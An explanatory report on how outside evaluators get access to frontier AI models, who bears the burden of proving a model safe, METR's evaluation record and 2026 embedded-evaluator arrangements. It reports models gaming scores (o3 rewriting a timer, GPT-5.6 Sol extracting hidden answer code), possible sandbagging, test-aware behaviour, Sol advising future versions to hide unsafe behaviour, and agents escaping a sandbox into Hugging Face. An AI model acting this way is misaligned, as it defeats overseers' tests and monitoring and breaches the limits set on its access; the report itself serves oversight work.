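# Who controls external evaluators' access to frontier AI models, and who must prove a model safe before release

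## What external evaluators do, and what a burden of proof is

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines how the company manages their risks. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. They keep their strongest models on their own servers, so an outsider who wants to test one before its release needs the developer's permission or a law that overrides the developer's refusal. A burden of proof is a rule that determines who must prove their case and who loses if the evidence is insufficient. For a model's release, the rule can require proof that the model is safe enough to release or proof that it is too dangerous.

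The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, expects external evaluators to confirm a company's own results, bring independent methods and add expertise. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, describes several kinds of test. Evaluators check whether a model could enable large-scale harm and whether it tends to deceive or sabotage. They also attack the model's safeguards to see if they hold, and measure how much the model helps real people carry out harmful tasks.

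A few organisations come up often in this field. METR is a nonprofit that measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers under voluntary agreements such as those OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Security firms sometimes get early access too, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes them from evaluators because they want the model for defending computer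 systems, whereas an evaluator's purpose is assurance.

### One question at three depths

For example, a developer that has trained a model but not yet released it might ask an outside tester whether the model could help an attacker break into a hospital's computer network.

The tester starts with the same chat window a customer would get. She describes the network and asks how to break in, and the model declines. She now knows that the model refuses this request in this wording, but not whether it could have planned the attack. Its training to refuse, or the filters that screen what users type and what the model writes, could be hiding that ability. An attacker may have weeks to look for a wording that gets past both.

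So she asks for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with the refusals or filters weakened or removed. This model starts the task but gets stuck halfway. To find out why, she reads its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which developers often hide from ordinary users. It may show that the model misunderstood the network from the start, or that its plan was sound but failed because of a badly configured tool, which a competent attacker would fix in an afternoon. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the general point that chains of thought help a tester tell refusals and apparent failures from the true limit of what a model can do.

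All the access described so far is black-box access in their taxonomy. The tester sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should never accept less, because black-box access at least gives concrete evidence about the system being audited. Its weakness is that nobody can try every input. Suppose the model produces a working attack once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who makes 100 attempts has roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

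Grey-box access adds some internal information. The tester may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each next piece of text. If she already has the text of a working attack, she can calculate how likely the model was to write it without generating outputs until it appears, though a differently worded attack needs its own calculation. She may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples she chooses. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that prompting did not, and so gives a better estimate of the worst case.

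White-box access opens the whole model to the tester, both its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it runs. The tester can alter that activity directly instead of relying on prompts, and can look inside for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate evaluations, but their evidence comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Developers have a reason to hold back, since deeper access brings an outsider closer to being able to copy the model. That risk is smaller if the tester works on the developer's premises or through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

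The evaluator may find nothing at any of these depths. That can mean that there is no danger, or that the test could not have found it. Whether a test can find a danger depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, warns that without good elicitation an evaluator may underestimate abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings.

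Specialists do not agree on where the boundaries lie. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box, as do Hurel and colleagues, although they take their levels from Charnock's paper. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a system in use, with no view into the model. A reader therefore learns little from a promise of "grey-box access" unless it lists what is included.

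### Staff, logs and documents

Our tester cannot learn from testing the model whether the filters she switched off will be running for every customer, or whether the developer's own engineers already use the model without them. Such use inside the company is called internal deployment, and it often begins well before any public release. To learn about it, she needs records and access to staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to the code, documentation, data and internal test findings around a model. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to incident reports, decision logs, board minutes and interviews with staff. They also want records of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run.

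Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The point about timing holds even though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion: it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

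Access to staff matters because documents contain only what somebody thought to write down. Employees "tell you what you're missing", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But broad access to a company can still fall short of full white-box access to its model. METR's staff at Anthropic have office space, company hardware and much of what the company's own risk assessors see, yet CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists model architecture among the things that stay off limits.

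### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, background information and time into three Access Levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, versions saved during training, reduced-safeguard versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low risk |
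| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, filter responses | Tool and run-time settings, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of internal activity, fine-tuning towards goals the tester sets, direct access to filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, rules on which employees can use what | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that hang on the result |

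The levels describe access and do not oblige anyone to grant it, though Charnock and colleagues match them to three readings of "appropriate" access in the European Code of Practice. They think AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier developers today. Practice has lagged most visibly on time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even AL1 specifies. A developer may mix levels, for example by sharing many documents but giving little access to the model, but one kind of access does not make up for another. Even for a tester who has read the full training data, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves) can be very hard to find from outside.

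### The terms of access

"Access" sounds like a single permission. It is really a bundle of decisions, and whoever makes them shapes what the evaluator can find. Together they make up the terms of access:

- Which version of the model the evaluator gets. Developers may go on changing a model during the weeks of testing, so the one that customers receive can differ from the one she examined.
- How deep she may look, from a chat window to the weights.
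- How long she has. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed.
- How much computing she can use, and who pays. The 3,000 attempts in the example above cost money, and a cap on queries can rule them out. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at the best level of current practice costs $300,000 to $600,000.
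- What the developer tells her about the model. For one of its evaluations METR received OpenAI's assurance that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is a good deal less than seeing those results.
- What she may publish, and who can cut it. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, CNA reports, evaluators need the company's approval to publish at all.
- Whether the arrangement continues, and who can end it. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee does not depend on the verdict may still believe that her next invitation does.

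### The four parts of a burden of proof

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must produce evidence that proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A judge or jury decides whether it has done so, and if it hasn't, the defendant is acquitted, even if guilty. A rule for releasing AI models must also settle who produces the evidence, how strong it must be, who judges it, and what happens if it falls short.

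The rule must specify whether the developer has to produce evidence that a model is safe or a regulator has to produce evidence that it is dangerous. This choice matters a great deal for AI because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator called in after an incident, who cannot get more access unless the holder of the model cooperates. If that regulator must also prove danger, it has to ask the developer for the evidence.

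A rule that assigns the burden of proof must also set a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence from the side carrying the burden has to be. "We found no sign that the model helps attackers" is a weaker claim than "the model gives attackers no meaningful help", and an evaluator who has only a week of chat access can support only the weaker one. A demanding standard would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the hospital example, whoever carries the burden would have to explain why the test was hard enough, why the filters will keep working, and what happens if they fail.

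Someone also has to decide whether the burden of proof has been met. This could be the developer's own executives, an independent auditor, a government agency or a court. If the executives decide, the developer is judging its own evidence, even if it carries the burden and has accepted a high standard.

Finally, the rule must specify how to treat missing evidence, whether nobody ran the test, time ran out or the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should make an adverse inference, which means assuming that the hidden evidence would have counted against the company. If the company and the auditor disagree, the dispute would go to arbitration. An adverse inference would make the auditor's report harsher but would not by itself stop a release.

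The burden of proof sets the default for whether a developer may release a model. Under a presumption of safety, the developer may release it unless someone shows that it is dangerous. A precautionary burden bars release until the developer shows that the model is acceptably safe.

Suppose the hospital tester gets one week with the model, only through a chat window, and finds no problems. If a model can be released unless someone shows it is unsafe, the release goes ahead, and the developer loses nothing by having kept her away from the weights. But if the model must first be shown to be safe, the evidence she couldn't gather is missing from the case for release. That blocks the release and gives the developer a reason to let her examine the weights.

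## Testing by company invitation: METR and other evaluators since 2023

Outside testers like the one in the hospital example have mostly worked by invitation, on terms the company agreed to. METR has tested models this way since GPT-4 and has published more about its terms than most testers, so its record is useful for tracking how those terms have changed.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let METR fine-tune them. METR also did not see the version that customers received, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded in its safety document that a reliable judgment would require evaluators to fine-tune and test the final model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders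 what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the release. METR later objected when people said it had "audited" the two models, and described the work as informal pilots.

The invitations then seem to have stopped for a while. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch pointed out that METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed otherwise. The blog suggested that companies might hesitate because early access can leak product plans or embarrassing examples of a model misbehaving, and because Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support. METR's own list of evaluations has a gap from March 2023 to August 2024. After that, reports done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic appear every few months.

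METR's test of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 lasted 15 days, according to the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the models. METR tested earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. It caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1 per cent of task attempts. In one task, which was to speed up a computation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by rewriting the timer.

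A model that cheats to raise its score might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and METR could not rule that out for o3. It saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show there. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes METR as acknowledging that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*, METR also said it had used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

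Other testers may have had even less time. TechBriefly (2025) reported that unnamed sources had less than a week with o3, compared with six months with GPT-4, whose worrying abilities they found only after two months. If this second-hand account is right, a 15-day test of GPT-4 would have missed those abilities. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of final models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI answered that the two are nearly identical.

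METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the model's system card, OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it asked for and let it read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive outside human control. But METR had not taken rigorous steps against sandbagging, so a capable enough model could have faked the results. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of information from OpenAI, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. METR also said that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to address it would already have passed.

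OpenAI also had to approve what METR published about GPT-5. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and lists METR's GPT-5 report among those it reviewed. Sample clauses from its contracts require written approval before any publication and treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. According to METR's Lucas Sato, METR redacted details of the assurances OpenAI gave, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

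By June 2026 the terms of access were much better. METR (2026) tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up the model's coding tools and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR's account does not give the length of the test.

Even so, METR could not get an estimate it trusted of Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model fails half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure, if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours,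 with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, since the same monitoring might catch something worse. METR could not tell whether later models would behave better or just learn to hide more. It wrote that to find out, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which testing before a release does not provide.

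OpenAI reviewed this report too. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

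### The Frontier Risk Report

METR next assessed companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. Because the report covered internal deployment, METR did not have to time its work around a product launch.

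METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve this public report, which was an improvement on the OpenAI contracts. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions after their comments. They still kept a good deal of control. Any company could have left the project without public notice before approving its own disclosures, so readers can't tell from the published list of four whether a fifth started and dropped out. Each company could also have METR remove or anonymize its non-public information,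 and METR told readers about a removal only if it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR lists a second exercise of this kind for August to October 2026.

### What depending on the company does

METR acknowledges in the same report that its need for good relations with companies affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit for that reason, was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.

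That last admission is the closest thing here to a documented case of softening, and it is a mild one. METR gives the omission as an example of how the relationship influenced its work, though a careful evaluator with no relationship to protect might also drop a claim it couldn't defend. Readers cannot judge for themselves because they cannot see the omitted claims.

However, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, a company whose access it needs. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and published the criticism with an updated version of the review and a list of the differences. In a separate review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk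 was very low but not negligible. It disputed how well Anthropic's tests could detect bad behaviour, and pointed to minor instances that they had missed. Both reviews came after Anthropic had released the model, so we don't know how either side would behave if a bad review could delay a launch.

We don't know whether companies drop evaluators who report unfavorable findings. The gap in METR's access after 2023 shows that companies can stop inviting an evaluator, but AI Lab Watch did not suggest that anyone was punishing METR. Retaliation would be hard to prove, because a company can decline to renew an arrangement for many ordinary reasons and doesn't have to explain its decision.

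Money is another source of dependence. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it accepts access and tokens (credits for running a model) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as payment or credits, which never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. Refusing a fee removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the company being tested may still determine how much testing the evaluator can afford.

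### How much testing a null result needs

The hospital tester's odds of missing a rare attack come from a simple formula, which also covers much rarer failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs, on average, and each run is independent of the others. Write *p* for the chance of failure in one run, so *p* is 0.0001. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is whatever is left:

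1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 runs on average, an evaluator with enough credits for 1,000 runs has a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If she doesn't see it, she would report that she found no danger. She would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A company whose customers run the model a million times a day should expect about 100 such failures a day.

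The formula also works in reverse. If all 1,000 runs go well, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). That may be good enough for a model that writes marketing copy, but not for one that can cause a disaster in a single run.

In its test of GPT-5, METR used another AI model to check 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. Even if the check would have caught every case and the runs were independent, this result rules out only sandbagging rates above roughly 1 in 260. Under the same assumptions, if GPT-5 sandbagged at a rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, METR had a 7.6 per cent chance of catching it.

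Deeper access can make up for some of this. An evaluator might find that switching off the safeguards, or fine-tuning the model, raises the failure rate to 1 in 100. She would then need only about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Her test would measure what the model can do with its protections weakened rather than how often customers will see the failure, but she would be unlikely to miss a serious failure that is rare in normal use. The company therefore affects how much evidence a null result provides when it decides how many runs an evaluator gets and which version of the model she tests.

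### Models that recognise a test

These calculations hold only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If a model fails once in 10,000 runs for customers but never when it classifies the situation as a test, then *p* is zero for the evaluator, and the formula gives zero however many runs she pays for.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently. It is the basis of *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing organisation AVERI. The developers of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, have reported that these models speculated in their reasoning about being tested. METR saw GPT-5 do the same. GPT-5 correctly named the test it was taking in one run but guessed wrong in others.

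To check whether this suspicion changes what a model does, Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning during tests for covert actions, meaning rule-breaking that the model hides. Removing the passages where o3 reasoned about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator who could only send o3 prompts would therefore have underestimated how often it acts covertly when it isn't reasoning about a test.

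An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought can discount the runs in which the model mentions a test, but Apollo argues that a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model's written reasoning mentioned a test at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Apollo concludes that external evaluators also need to see a model's internal activity, and that they should get this access by default wherever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging.

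It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator suppress the part of a model's internal activity that represents "this is a test" and see how the model then behaves. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo's general principle is that if a company's own testers needed some form of access to reach their conclusions, outsiders should have something equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

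A sceptical developer could reasonably object to parts of this. Apollo tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, which is a much stronger claim than rates of 0.8 or 6.5 per cent can support. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, not access to its internal activity. Apollo would also be among the first to benefit from deeper access. But the best evidence on hidden awareness comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, which outsiders can't check without similar access. That is a good reason for parity of access even if the problem turns out to be smaller than Apollo fears.

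### Researchers without an invitation

Some researchers test models without asking the developer. This is easy when the developer has published the model's weights. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families without the companies' involvement. To test a closed model, a researcher has to open an account like any other customer and accept the terms of service.

Those terms often forbid the research. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to jailbreak their models (trick them past their safeguards), even to look for threats to national security. Companies often blocked safety research through such terms or by suspending researchers who reported flaws. Stanford HAI says the terms imply a threat of legal action, though its summary cites no lawsuit. The threat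 can still deter researchers, especially those without a university's lawyers to defend them.

The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who test in good faith won't lose their accounts or face legal action for it. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have something like this, through company policies, established rules for reporting flaws, and protections from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same in AI. Many of the companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. But when the Stanford team reviewed the policies of seven major developers, it found that, as of February 2025, none offered comprehensive protection. Some paid rewards for finding security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research.

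A safe harbour has to distinguish researchers from people who claim to be doing research to get dangerous answers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and would write the rules so that nobody escapes liability for real harm. Even a generous safe harbour would not give researchers deeper access. They would keep their accounts, but they would still be testing the public product after its release, through the same chat window as everyone else.

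### Proposals for common terms

Invited evaluators have a different problem in that each negotiates alone. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as custom-made and rarely public, and the standards for such work as "nascent". They want standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot seek out a lenient auditor. Under their proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine and choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. The company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

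After the Frontier Risk Report, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Such standards would not fund the assessments, though. Philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far, but it is unpredictable and too small. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would therefore have frontier developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members and providing the first money.

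## Evaluators inside the companies: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, but it would not give them more access to the companies' internal work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators into their offices to examine some of how the companies train, use and monitor their models.

### What a test of the finished model misses

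Some problems arise in training and may not be visible afterwards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who receives only the finished model would have no particular reason to suspect this, and would need the training records or versions of the model saved during training to find it.

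Other problems depend on the company as much as on the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, focuses on the AI agents that developers use in their own research and operations. How dangerous such an agent is depends partly on its permissions, whether the company monitors it, and whether anyone responds to alarms. An evaluator who works through an interface sees the model only in a set-up she built herself, so she learns nothing about any of these factors.

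The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was a failure of this kind. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise, hundreds of the company's agents left their test environment and got into the platform's systems. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An outside tester might have measured the same model's hacking skills accurately through an interface, but would not have known whether OpenAI's test environment could contain it.

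TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many AI safety researchers, including Apollo's, believe outside observers stationed in the company could have prevented the break-in. That is hard to establish, because an evaluator examining the test environment might have noticed the weakness, but one who had spent the month reading training data would not have.

Charnock and colleagues list further advantages. A company can show evaluators sensitive systems more safely on its own premises than over the internet, and evaluators can discuss a surprising result in person with the engineer responsible. If something goes wrong, they already know the systems and have permission to look at them. The main drawback is that evaluators will come across more secrets, sometimes by accident. They may also find something embarrassing or legally awkward, and helping them takes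 staff time. The paper suggests that companies could supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take out of the building, and have them agree to a waiting period before joining a competitor.

### The first engagements

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, attacking those systems to find where they fail. Anthropic opened only some of them to the exercise, a pilot that left most of the company's internal use of AI unexamined.

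After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at its offices in July and August investigating what its agents had done. The investigators could examine internal records of the incident, but Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. This meant they could not use the model to test explanations for the agents' behavior. There was also far too much material for a few people to read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

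The limits caused friction inside OpenAI. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, who became OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR published its report in late August. Although its inquiry was limited, the public learned a good deal from it about the scale of the incident that only OpenAI could otherwise have disclosed.

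METR and Redwood also took part in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The pilot examined the company's monitoring system, not the break-in, so it seems to have been separate from the Hugging Face investigation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, and both could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

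The reviews found weaknesses in how both companies monitored their agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its pilot, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, so the public has to rely on the company's claim.

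### The September pledges and what they left open

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which he considered key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they publicly describe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they generally supported the idea.

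The phrase "employee-like access" can mean a lot or very little. An accountant and a senior safety researcher are both employees, but only one of them can open the training logs. Within a week, more than 100 people had signed an open letter that gave the idea some content, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
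- Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, their findings and the terms they work under, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
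- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable work that produces unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that they can count on in such a case.
- Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. Sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties can stay closed.

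The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, three organisations that do this kind of work and would benefit from generous terms. But some of the conditions would cost evaluators money, since an organisation that sells other services to a developer could not also be its evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues pose seven questions that a company and an evaluator have to settle, set out the options for each, and say which they would choose.

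| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems and practices can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend | All three at a minimum, with other areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Access to infrastructure, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers. The company gives specific reasons for any refusal |
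| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous. Periodic reviews of flexible length only as an interim step |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, handling of information, independence, legal protection | All agreed in advance |
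| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that a review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter. The company has a narrow right to redact, and evaluators say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an independent oversight body, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body. In time, government too if other means fail |

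Two of the paper's authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the letter, so the two documents are not fully independent. Neither document would give evaluators the power to stop anything. Under the paper's proposals, an evaluator who thought a model too dangerous to use could take her concerns to the board and publish them in her next report. The company would then have to say publicly which of her recommendations it meant to adopt, but it could still use the model.

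### What Anthropic has put in place

On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR, covering six people. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the company's post, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material.

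Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can make METR redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This arrangement is a clear improvement on OpenAI's summer pilot, and it seems to have taken some negotiating. According to CNA, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

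Only METR has these terms, because it is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, which is for narrow investigations, and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

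Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The work is similar, but Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides whether to admit them, while banks have no such control over their examiners. Experts told Reuters that this made them concerned about the evaluators' independence.

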